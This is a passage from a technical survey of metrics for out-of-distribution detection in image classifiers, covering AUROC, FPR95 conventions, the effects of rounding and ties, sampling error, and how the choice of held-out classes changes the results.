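Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found this problem when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, and then found that the 32-bit default also caused it (*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, 2022). Their AUROC measures how well MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions, rather than known from unknown images, but rounding affects both in the same way. The table shows their results, in percent, for two networks on CIFAR-10.

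| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.35 | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |
| Vision transformer | 98.76 | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |

At 32 bits, rounding errors affected 82 percent of the transformer's scores but only 1.5 percent of the convolutional network's. The transformer therefore looked much worse than the convolutional network at flagging its own mistakes, although it was slightly better. More accurate networks tend to be more confident, so this error may well have grown as classifiers improved.

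Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a constant first. The 64-bit option seems safer because dividing the logits can reorder the images when there are three or more classes. For example, an image with logits of 4, 2 and −20 has an MSP of 0.88, and one with 4, 1 and 1 has an MSP of 0.91. Halving all the logits changes these scores to 0.73 and 0.69, so the first image now scores higher. MLS avoids the problem because it doesn't use the softmax.

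The attack paper also defines a "conservative" AUROC, which gives no credit for ties. In the worked example it would be 16/20 = 0.80. A detector that gives every input the same score gets 0 under this definition, while one that assigns random scores still gets about 0.5, even though neither provides any information. Half credit gives both about 0.5, which is a good reason to keep it and report the number of ties separately. Testers should also check that their code handles ties. A program that adds tied images to the curve one at a time would give 0.85 or 0.80 in the example, depending on whether the known image comes first in the file.

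### How far apart the scores are

A simple model helps to show what a given AUROC means. Suppose the known and unknown scores both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation, and the known mean is d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random known score and a random unknown score is then also Gaussian, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2 in the same units. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

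AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than x.

| d | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

Equal increases in the separation d produce smaller and smaller gains in AUROC, so a rise from 0.92 to 0.98 takes as much extra separation as a rise from 0.76 to 0.92. In this model, the plain classifier's average AUROC of 0.677 on the CIFAR-10 splits of Neal and colleagues corresponds to a d of 0.65, and its 0.978 on handwritten digits corresponds to a d of about 2.8.

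Real MSP scores don't look Gaussian, since they bunch up just below 1. The formula still holds if some order-preserving rescaling would make both groups Gaussian with equal spread, because such a rescaling doesn't change AUROC. When the spreads differ, ROC curves with quite different shapes can have the same AUROC.

### Averaging over thresholds nobody would use

AUROC is the average true-positive rate as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1. It doesn't require choosing a threshold because it gives all false-positive rates equal weight. In the upper half of that range, the detector accepts most unknown inputs, and few people would want to use it at those thresholds.

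Two detectors can have the same AUROC even though each is better for a different use. Hypothetical detector A scores 60 percent of known images above every unknown one and can't distinguish the other 40 percent from unknown images. Hypothetical detector B scores 60 percent of unknown images below every known one and can't distinguish the other 40 percent from known images. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. At a threshold that accepts 5 percent of unknown images, A accepts 62 percent of known images and B accepts only 12.5 percent. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images, A accepts 87.5 percent of unknown images and B accepts 38 percent.

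The partial AUC addresses this by measuring the area over a limited range of false-positive rates. Between 0 and 0.1, the average true-positive rate is 0.62 for A and 0.125 for B. But the result depends on the chosen range, and when two curves cross, a small change to the range can reverse which detector scores higher. Unlike the full AUC, the partial AUC also depends on which group is treated as positive, because a false-positive rate below 0.1 with known images as positives corresponds to a true-positive rate above 0.9 with unknown images as positives.

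Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a deeper objection. Let c_k be the cost of rejecting a known input and c_u the cost of accepting an unknown one, and let π_k and π_u be the shares of known and unknown inputs. The average cost per input is

c_k π_k (1 − true-positive rate) + c_u π_u (false-positive rate).

The best threshold T balances the two kinds of error, so that moving it slightly would cost as much as it saves. This happens where

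c_u/c_k = π_k f_k(T) / (π_u f_u(T)),

with f_k(T) and f_u(T) standing for how densely the known and unknown scores cluster around T. Every threshold is thus the best one for some cost ratio, but the ratio depends on how the detector distributes its scores.

Hand showed that ranking classifiers by AUROC is the same as ranking them by their average cost at the best thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how often scores near it occur in the test. The resulting weights on relative costs differ from one classifier to another. In the Gaussian model with equally many known and unknown inputs, a detector with d = 1 has 96 percent of the weight on cost ratios between 1:10 and 10:1, while a detector with d = 3 has only 22 percent. But the harm from accepting an unknown object depends on the application, not the detector. Hand proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same distribution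 of relative costs for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the objection doesn't touch the pair-counting meaning of AUROC, which is the same for every classifier. They also challenged the assumption that users find the best threshold for their costs. If the user instead sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test input, and all relative costs are equally likely, the expected cost for groups of equal size is

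1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2,

on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights no longer depend on the classifier. The reply has particular force for unknown classes, because finding the best threshold requires knowing how unknown inputs will score. On the other hand, nobody sets a threshold by picking an input at random, and under this rule even a perfect detector has an expected cost of 1/4.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) then restated the objection without referring to misclassification costs. They convert each classifier's scores into probabilities and argue that people's beliefs about which probability threshold they will use shouldn't depend on the classifier, whereas AUROC implies that they do. They accept that AUROC is consistent in screening problems, where a fixed share of inputs is assigned to one class. For example, a team might have time to inspect only the 5 percent of images with the lowest scores.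 But AUROC then treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a gain in AUROC as a practical gain. It matters much less when one detector's curve lies above another's everywhere, because the first detector is then at least as good however the two kinds of error are weighted. That may be uncommon. Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, in which a single classifier had the best curve throughout on only one dataset. When curves cross, papers should show the curves or report results at thresholds that someone might use.

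### Pooling the known classes

AUROC also averages over classes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) writes this out for groups of detected objects, and the same formula applies to classes:

AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h w_g v_h A_gh.

Here w_g is the share of known images that belong to class g, v_h is the share of unknown images that belong to class h, and A_gh is the AUROC for those two classes alone. Because the overall AUROC is an average, it can be high even when the result for one class is very poor. If five of six equally common known classes have an AUROC of 0.98 against the unknown images and the sixth has 0.50, the overall AUROC is 0.90. A detector with 0.90 on every class would have the same overall AUROC, but the first detector would be useless to someone who mostly photographs the sixth class.

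Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is within each group. The object-detection paper gives an example in which small and large objects each make up half of the known and half of the unknown objects. The detector measures distance from the training data, which is typically 10 standard deviations greater for small known objects than for large ones. Within each size, the unknown objects are a further two standard deviations away, so AUROC is 0.92. Comparing objects of different sizes is meaningless because large unknown objects are closer to the training data than small known ones, and including these comparisons lowers the pooled AUROC to about 0.71. A single threshold that accepts 95 percent of all known objects rejects 10 percent of the small ones and almost none of the large ones.

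*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested seven trained networks and found that a single threshold gave very different true-positive rates for different known classes. Computing a separate AUROC for each known class against all the unknown images would show which classes the detector separates poorly, without new data or training. These AUROCs would still not measure whether the classifier labels the accepted images correctly.

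### Sampling error

A different sample of test images from the same classes would give a slightly different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil estimate the standard error of an AUROC of θ as

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n_k − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_u − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_k n_u)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random known inputs both score higher than one random unknown input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random known input scores higher than both of two random unknown inputs. We can compute both directly from the scores, but Hanley and McNeil also approximate them from θ alone as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

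For an AUROC of 0.9 with 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and the standard error is 0.003. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.894 to 0.906. With 60 known and 40 unknown images, the standard error would be 0.03, and the interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ make the standard error depend slightly on which group is treated as positive. For the larger test, it is 0.0035 instead of 0.0030 when the unknown images are the positive group, although the AUROC stays the same.

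Differences between detectors are often small enough that the number of test images matters. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically improve on the AUROC of plain softmax confidence by only 1 to 5 percent. A test with 10,000 images can detect most gains of that size, but one with 100 images usually can't. When two detectors score the same images, their errors tend to be correlated, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than the two separate standard errors suggest.

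The formula treats the classes and the trained network as fixed, but in class-split tests these often cause more variation in AUROC than the sample of test images does. For the plain classifier on CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.038 across their five splits. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for any one split, roughly a seventh as large. Adding more test images of the same classes would reduce only the standard error.

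## What the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall measures

FPR95 comes from a single point on the ROC curve. The tester chooses the threshold at which the detector correctly identifies 95 percent of the positive group, then reports the share of the negative group that the detector misclassifies as positive. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0 percent.

### From scores to a percentage

Suppose that known images count as positive and that the test is a CIFAR-10 split with 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images. The calculation has four steps:

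1. Sort the 6,000 known scores from highest to lowest.
2. Take the 5,700th score as the threshold, because 5,700 is 95 percent of 6,000.
3. Count the unknown images that score at or above the threshold.
4. Divide that count by 4,000.

If 1,440 unknown images reach the threshold, FPR95 is 36 percent.

A small test may have no threshold with a recall of exactly 95 percent. In the nine-image example used for the ROC curve, the known images scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and the unknown ones scored 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Accepting four of the five known images gives a recall of 80 percent, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55, where recall is 100 percent. Two of the four unknown images score at least 0.55, so FPR95 is 50 percent.

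Like AUROC, FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores, and the proportion of known to unknown images in the test doesn't affect it. A detector with random scores has an FPR95 of about 95 percent, as *OOD-RL-Bench* notes, because a threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images also accepts about 95 percent of unknown ones. Its AUROC is 50 percent. A detector that gives every input the same score has an FPR95 of 100 percent, because it can reach the required recall only by accepting everything.

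### Two choices of positive group

The calculation above follows *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters each image before computing MSP. The paper treats known images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops of TinyImageNet photographs as the unknown images, FPR95 was 34.7 percent for MSP and 4.3 percent for ODIN, which had been tuned on images from the same source.

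*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unknown examples as positive. FPR95 is then the share of known examples wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unknown examples. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the OpenOOD benchmark, also treats unknown examples as positive, citing the machine-learning custom of calling the anomalous group positive.

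Similar FPR95 figures can therefore describe opposite errors. For MSP on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues report that 34.9 percent of known images are rejected, averaged over several sources of unknown images. Liang and colleagues report 34.7 percent for TinyImageNet crops, but their figure is the share of unknown images accepted.

In the nine-image example, if unknown images are the positive class, the detector must reject all four of them to reach 95 percent recall, since rejecting three would give only 75 percent. To do so, it must reject every image that scores 0.90 or less, including three of the five known images. FPR95 is therefore 60 percent, compared with 50 percent when known images are the positive class, although the scores are the same and AUROC is 0.825 either way.

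The two conventions use different points on the same ROC curve. When the curve is drawn with known images as positive, the known-positive FPR95 is the horizontal position at which the curve reaches a height of 0.95. Catching 95 percent of unknown images means accepting 5 percent of them, so the unknown-positive FPR95 is 1 minus the curve's height at a horizontal position of 0.05. A detector can therefore do well under one convention and poorly under the other.

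### When the scores have unequal spreads

The difference can be large in the Gaussian model. Suppose the known scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unknown scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. AUROC is Φ(2/√5) = 0.81 under both conventions.

When known inputs are the positive class, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, because 95 percent of a Gaussian distribution lies above that point. The threshold is therefore 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and 1 − Φ(0.355/2), or 43 percent, of unknown inputs score above it.

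When unknown inputs are the positive class, 95 percent of them must score below the threshold. The threshold is therefore 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, at 0 + 1.645 × 2 = 3.29. The false-positive rate is the share of known inputs that also score below it, which is Φ(3.29 − 2), or 90 percent.

The unknown-positive figure is much worse because the unknown scores are widely spread, and a few of them are higher than most known scores. Catching those few requires a threshold above most known scores. Under the known-positive convention, the detector accepts these high-scoring unknown inputs, and each counts as one error however high it scores. If the known scores had the larger spread, the known-positive figure would be the worse one.

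For any two Gaussian distributions with means Δ apart and standard deviations σ_k (known) and σ_u (unknown), the formulas are

known-positive FPR95 = Φ((1.645σ_k − Δ)/σ_u),

unknown-positive FPR95 = Φ((1.645σ_u − Δ)/σ_k).

When the spreads are equal, both reduce to

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d),

where d is the separation in standard deviations. At d = 2, FPR95 is 36 percent under either convention.

This last formula allows a rough check on real results. ODIN's AUROC on the TinyImageNet crops was 99.1 percent, which corresponds to a d of 3.3. The formula then gives an FPR95 of 4.5 percent, close to the actual 4.3 percent. For MSP, with an AUROC of 95.3 percent, it gives 23 percent, well below the actual 34.7 percent. A long tail of known images with low confidence could explain the gap, since it would lower the threshold.

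The better convention depends on which error someone needs to limit. Treating known images as positive suits a system that must reject no more than a fixed share of ordinary inputs, and its threshold can be set using only known images, which are available before deployment. Treating unknown images as positive suits a system that must catch nearly all foreign objects, but setting its threshold requires examples of them.

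### Definitions in recent papers and in software

Papers published in 2026 still use both conventions. Rozumnyi and colleagues define FPR95 as the fraction of unknown images accepted, as do Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. In research on graphs, *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it as the rate at which known samples are mistaken for unknown ones. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026), which is about detecting unfamiliar nodes in networks such as social graphs, uses the same definition. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) defines it in terms of "negative" and "positive" samples without specifying which are known and which are unknown.

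Software libraries also differ in which inputs they treat as positive. In the Python library detectors, known inputs are positive. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, unknown inputs are positive, but the accompanying notes refer readers to the ODIN paper for an explanation of FPR95. That paper uses the opposite convention, so someone who followed the reference would misread the result. Unknown inputs are also positive in torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr*. Its function accepts a setting for the positive label, but the calculation never uses it.

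The libraries also differ in what they do when no threshold gives exactly 95 percent recall. Both detectors and pytorch-ood take the first point on the curve with a recall of at least 95 percent, while torch-uncertainty takes the point with the recall nearest to 95 percent, even if it is lower. A disabled line in detectors would interpolate between neighbouring points instead.

These rules give almost identical results on large tests with few ties, but can give very different results when there are many. Suppose unknown images are the positive class and rounding gives 7 percent of them an MSP of exactly 1. A detector can reject the other 93 percent, but the next threshold rejects every image. pytorch-ood would use that threshold and report an FPR95 of 100 percent. torch-uncertainty would use the threshold with 93 percent recall, because it is closer to 95, and report the share of known images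 with an MSP below 1.

A related metric, detection error, has the same problem of one name for several quantities. Liang and colleagues define it at 95 percent recall as

0.5 × (1 − 0.95) + 0.5 × FPR95.

Detection error at 95 percent recall equals 2.5 percentage points plus half of FPR95, so it adds no information to FPR95. Another definition takes the smallest error over all thresholds and weights the two groups by their sizes in the test set. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report an FPR95 of 30.5 percent and a detection error of 8.8 percent. The formula would give 17.8 percent, so their figure presumably also comes from a search over thresholds.

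The simplest remedy is to describe the result in words, such as "the detector accepted 36 percent of unknown images when it accepted 95 percent of known ones". From here on, FPR95 treats known classes as positive unless otherwise noted.

### Why AUROC and FPR95 can disagree

AUROC places only loose limits on FPR95. If FPR95 is p, the ROC curve is below 0.95 to the left of p, and between 0.95 and 1 from there on. The area under the curve must therefore satisfy

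0.95(1 − p) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.05p.

A detector with an FPR95 of 36 percent can have any AUROC from 0.61 to 0.98. A detector that accepts every unknown image at 95 percent recall can still have an AUROC of up to 0.95.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Hypothetical detector A is the equal-spread Gaussian case with d = 2. Hypothetical detector B scores 90 percent of known images above every unknown image, but its scores for the other 10 percent follow the same distribution as its scores for unknown images. B's AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To reach 95 percent recall, B has to accept half of that other 10 percent, and the threshold that does so also accepts half of the unknown images, so B's FPR95 is 50 percent.

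| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Unknown images accepted at 90% recall | 24% | 0% |
| Unknown images accepted at 95% recall (FPR95) | 36% | 50% |
| Unknown images accepted at 99% recall | 63% | 90% |
| Known images rejected when 95% of unknown images are caught | 36% | 9.5% |

B has the better AUROC, but A has the better FPR95. Their ROC curves cross at a recall of about 93 percent, and B accepts fewer unknown images below that point. B is therefore the better choice when rejecting one known image in ten is acceptable, and A is better when the limit is one in twenty. The last row of the table shows that B would be better on both metrics if unknown images counted as positive, so a change of convention can also reverse a ranking.

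AUROC and FPR95 can also rank results differently for real detectors. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of unknown image. MSP had a slightly better AUROC on images of random noise than on TinyImageNet crops (84.3 against 82.0 percent), but a far worse FPR95 (99.2 against 66.6 percent). At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-100 photographs, it accepted an even larger share of the noise images.

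A detector can have an AUROC of 84.3 percent and an FPR95 of 100 percent when the unknown images, here noise, all receive similar scores. If every noise image had the same score, this AUROC would mean that the score was higher than 15.7 percent of the known scores. The threshold for 95 percent recall would be lower than the noise score, because only 5 percent of known images score below that threshold, so the detector would accept all the noise. Raising the threshold just above the noise score would reject all the noise and about 16 percent of the known images. FPR95 would therefore be about 16 percent, instead of 100 percent, if the unknown images were treated as the positive class.

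Unknown images with very high scores also affect the two metrics differently. An unknown image just above the threshold adds as much to FPR95 as one that scores above every known image, but the second image lowers AUROC more because it outscores more known images. On the industrial images of Krumpl and colleagues, MLS had a lower FPR95 than MSP (54.2 against 62.3 percent) but a lower AUROC (75.5 against 81.1 percent). MLS may have rejected more of the unknown images while giving some of the rest very high scores. These figures are averages over four tasks, two kinds of network and four kinds of unknown image, so the pattern may not hold in every test.

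AUROC and FPR95 sometimes favor the same detectors. Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 detectors, and the best eight by average AUROC are also the best eight by average FPR95, in the same order. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the same detector is best by both metrics for eight of the nine kinds of disturbance. A detector with a large lead tends to lead on both metrics, and the rankings are more likely to differ among detectors of similar quality.

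### Why 95 percent

The definition of FPR95 gives no reason to prefer 95 percent to other recall levels. Hendrycks and colleagues define the false-positive rate at N percent recall and cite earlier papers that used it. They argue that "one strict threshold" makes it easier to tell strong detectors apart, since their AUROCs may all be close to 100 percent. They report false-positive rates at 95 percent recall for images but 90 percent for text, so those two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

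The table shows how much the level matters for Gaussian scores with equal spread.

| Separation d | AUROC | FPR90 | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

AUROC changes little between d = 3 and d = 4, while FPR99 falls from 25 to 5 percent. A strict recall level is therefore useful for comparing good detectors but less useful for weak ones, which all accept most of the unknown images.

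Krumpl and colleagues propose also reporting FPR99, arguing that "rejecting 5% of good data is typically unacceptable" in real applications. A grain-sorting machine set to 95 percent recall would throw away one good grain in twenty, even if there were no foreign material to remove. At 99 percent recall, it would throw away one good grain in a hundred but let more foreign material through.

Measuring at 99 percent recall instead of 95 changes the order of the detectors considerably. OpenMax and ATS, two methods that adjust the network's output probabilities, had nearly the same average FPR95 (32.0 and 32.3 percent). At 99 percent recall, OpenMax accepted 71.4 percent of unknown images and ATS only 42.8 percent, and OpenMax fell from fourth place to thirteenth. On public photographs unrelated to the training data, OpenMax had an AUROC of 95.2 percent but an FPR99 of 60.6 percent.

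Either OpenMax's AUROC or its FPR95 would badly mislead a factory that can tolerate only 1 percent waste. But 99 percent recall is also a convention, and a poor choice when a person can quickly check each rejected image. Reporting the false-positive rate at several recall levels, or plotting the upper part of the ROC curve, lets readers use the level that suits them.

A fixed threshold also makes it easy to see which classes cause the errors. The overall FPR95 is the average of the acceptance rates for the unknown classes, weighted by the number of images in each. In a task where the known classes were kinds of almond, the best detector overall, GRAM, accepted 93.4 percent of rye flakes and 90.6 percent of wood pellets at the 95 percent threshold. Rye flakes look somewhat like pieces of almond, but people can easily tell wood pellets from almonds. Under the unknown-positive convention, the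 same breakdown would show which known classes raise the most false alarms.

### Sampling error

A new sample of test images would change FPR95 in two ways. A different share of the unknown images would exceed any given threshold, and the new known images would move the threshold itself.

Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate the first effect. For a fixed threshold and n_u unknown images, the standard error of a false-positive rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n_u). This is largest when p is 50 percent, so for their 655 unknown images it is at most 1.95 percentage points. They also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger benchmarks they compared. The standard deviation of FPR95 across subsets was between 1.39 and 1.80 percentage points, in line with the formula.

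Their calculation leaves out the error in the threshold. To include it, let s be the slope of the trade-off at the threshold: the number of extra percentage points of unknown images that the detector accepts for each extra point of known images. With n_k known images, the approximate standard error is

SE = √{p(1 − p)/n_u + s² × 0.95 × 0.05/n_k}.

In the Gaussian case with d = 2, the unknown scores are 3.6 times as dense as the known scores around the threshold, so s = 3.6. With 6,000 known images, the true recall at the estimated threshold has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, which multiplied by s gives an error of 1.0 point in FPR95. The sample of 4,000 unknown images contributes another 0.76 points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the total standard error is 1.3 points. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the threshold. With a tenth as many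 images of each kind, the total standard error would be about 4 points.

The threshold adds much less error in the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, because they had 48,365 known images. If the slope there was also about 3.6, the threshold added about 0.4 points of error, compared with nearly 2 points from the 655 unknown images. Leaving out the threshold's error was reasonable there, but doing so in a typical class split would understate the total error.

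In the d = 2 case, AUROC has a standard error of only 0.27 points, about a fifth of the figure for FPR95. This comparison exaggerates the difference in noise, because the same improvement in a detector changes FPR95 more than AUROC. Increasing d from 2 to 2.1 raises AUROC by 1.0 point and lowers FPR95 by 3.7 points, so the standard error is 27 percent of the improvement for AUROC and 35 percent for FPR95. FPR95 is still noisier because it depends on the position of one threshold, while AUROC uses the order of all the scores.

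Errors in the labels can matter as much as the choice of sample. The 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues make up 1.3 percent of the ImageNet-1k validation set, and most benchmarks would count them as known. If the same share of the images labelled known in the d = 2 case actually showed unknown objects and received scores typical of them, AUROC would fall from 92.1 to 91.6 percent. FPR95 would rise from 36 to 39 percent, because many of the mislabelled images would be among the lowest-scoring 5 percent of images labelled known, which determine the threshold.

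At stricter recall levels, the threshold depends on even fewer images. In the d = 2 case with 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images, FPR99 has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 for FPR95. Krumpl and colleagues acknowledge that FPR99 needs a large test set and present their dataset's size as an advantage. Two of their tasks have about 100,000 known test images each, but the almond task has only about 2,700. Its FPR99 threshold depends on the 27 or so lowest-scoring almonds, however many unknown images the test includes.

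## How the choice of held-out classes changes the result

Choosing different classes can change a detector's result much more than sampling new images from the same classes. Vaze and colleagues used one network design and one detection score, the maximum logit score (MLS), and measured AUROCs from 83.0 to 99.3 percent on the six standard image tasks. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how difficult the class split is. Researchers have tried to measure that difficulty by counting the classes and by comparing what the classes contain.

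### Openness

Openness is based on the idea that a test gets harder as unknown classes make up more of it. Neal and colleagues, following Scheirer and colleagues, define it as

openness = 1 − √(K/M),

where K is the number of known classes and M is the number of classes in the test, including the known ones. Openness is 0 when every test class is known, and it approaches 1 as the number of unknown classes grows.

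Scheirer and colleagues originally used a slightly different formula, 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)), where the target classes are the ones the classifier has to recognise. If the classifier trains only on its K target classes, this becomes 1 − √(2K/(K + M)). A CIFAR-10 split with six known classes then has an openness of 0.13 instead of 0.23, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The two formulas still rank such tasks the same way, because both depend only on the ratio of M to K.

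The table shows openness by the formula of Neal and colleagues, next to the AUROC that Vaze and colleagues measured for MLS.

| Task | Known classes (K) | Test classes (M) | Openness | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 10 | 0.23 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 | 10 | 0.23 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 10 | 0.23 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 14 | 0.47 | 97.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 200 | 0.68 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 54 | 0.73 | 96.5 |

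Openness is a poor predictor of difficulty in these tasks. The first three tasks have the same openness, but their AUROCs differ by up to 5.7 points. CIFAR+50 has the highest openness but is easier than CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the known classes in CIFAR+50 are all vehicles and the unknown ones are mostly or entirely animals, whereas a CIFAR-10 split can make cats known and dogs unknown.

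The number of unknown classes should also matter little for a mathematical reason. AUROC is an average over classes, so its expected value is the same for 10 unknown classes as for 50 if a tester draws equally large classes at random from one pool. Drawing more classes only makes the average vary less from draw to draw. Openness matters more for accuracy and F1, because a test with more unknown classes usually has a larger share of unknown images.

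### Measuring similarity instead

Vaze and colleagues designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Three of its four parts use datasets that each cover a single kind of object: birds, cars or aircraft. The bird dataset, CUB, has 200 species, and each image comes with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues turned these labels into a measure of difficulty as follows:

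1. For each species, calculate the share of images that show each attribute. This gives a list of 312 numbers.
2. Scale each list to a length of one. To compare two species, multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for species with no attributes in common.
3. For each unknown species, find its highest similarity to any known species.
4. Sort the unknown species by this number and divide them into easy, medium and hard groups, with the most similar species in the hard group.

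Here is the calculation for four made-up species and three attributes.

| Species | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Webbed feet | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Known B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | | |
| Unknown C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Unknown D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Species C has a maximum similarity of 0.97 and would be hard to reject, because it looks much like species A. Species D has a maximum of 0.42 and would be easier.

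The benchmark has 100 known bird species and 100 unknown ones, of which 32 are easy, 34 medium and 34 hard. Vaze and colleagues drew a million random sets of known species and kept the one that made the unknown species hardest, so a random split of the same birds would probably be easier.

The other datasets need different measures of difficulty. For aircraft, an easy unknown class comes from a manufacturer with no known classes. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known class but belongs to a different family, and a hard one is a different variant within a known family. For cars, the measure relies on class names, which give the make, model, body type and year. The hardest unknown cars differ from a known class only in the year. Vaze and colleagues consider the car groups the most difficult to define, because cars with similar names don't always look similar.

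For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues measured the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them in the dataset's category tree. They added up each candidate class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, sorted the candidates by the total, and selected 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard ones. An unknown class that is very similar to one known class could still count as easy if the other 999 are far away. The bird measure avoids this problem by using only the most similar known class.

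Wang and colleagues later tested MLS on all four parts. The hard column combines the medium and hard groups where both exist.

| Dataset | Known classes | AUROC, easy (%) | AUROC, hard (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3 | 79.3 | 9.0 |
| Cars | 98 | 94.0 | 82.2 | 11.8 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7 | 82.6 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.3 | 75.1 | 5.2 |

The easy and hard ImageNet tests both have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so their openness is the same, 0.29. In the original experiments of Vaze and colleagues, AUROC was still 5 to 6 points lower on the hard classes for both methods they tried. When they instead chose unknown classes at random and increased their number from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 0.29 to 0.70, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

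"Easy" and "hard" are relative to the other unknown classes in the same dataset. The easy ImageNet classes have a lower AUROC than the hard aircraft classes, perhaps because a classifier with 1,000 varied classes has more chances to mistake an unknown image for one of them. A paper that reports a result on "hard" unknown classes should therefore name the dataset.

The groups also contain different numbers of images, which affects some metrics. Vaze and colleagues report average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, with unknown images as the positives. For MLS on aircraft, it falls from 69.2 percent on the easy group to 58.2 on the medium and 39.6 on the hard. But the number of unknown images also falls, from 667 to 565 to 433, while the number of known images stays at 1,668. That change alone would lower the average precision of a detector with random scores from about 29 to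 21 percent.

### Near and far unknowns

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection often sort whole datasets instead into near unknowns, which resemble the known classes, and far unknowns, which are quite different. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) treats CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near unknowns for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and textures, handwritten digits and letters as far unknowns. It also counts a class split of CIFAR-100 as near.

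Where to draw the line between near and far is partly a matter of judgement. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to measure it instead. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers, then calculated four distances between the known and unknown datasets. Two compare the overall distributions of images, one compares each unknown image with the average image of the nearest known class, and one compares each unknown image with the names of the known classes. They then sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far groups by running a clustering algorithm on these distances.

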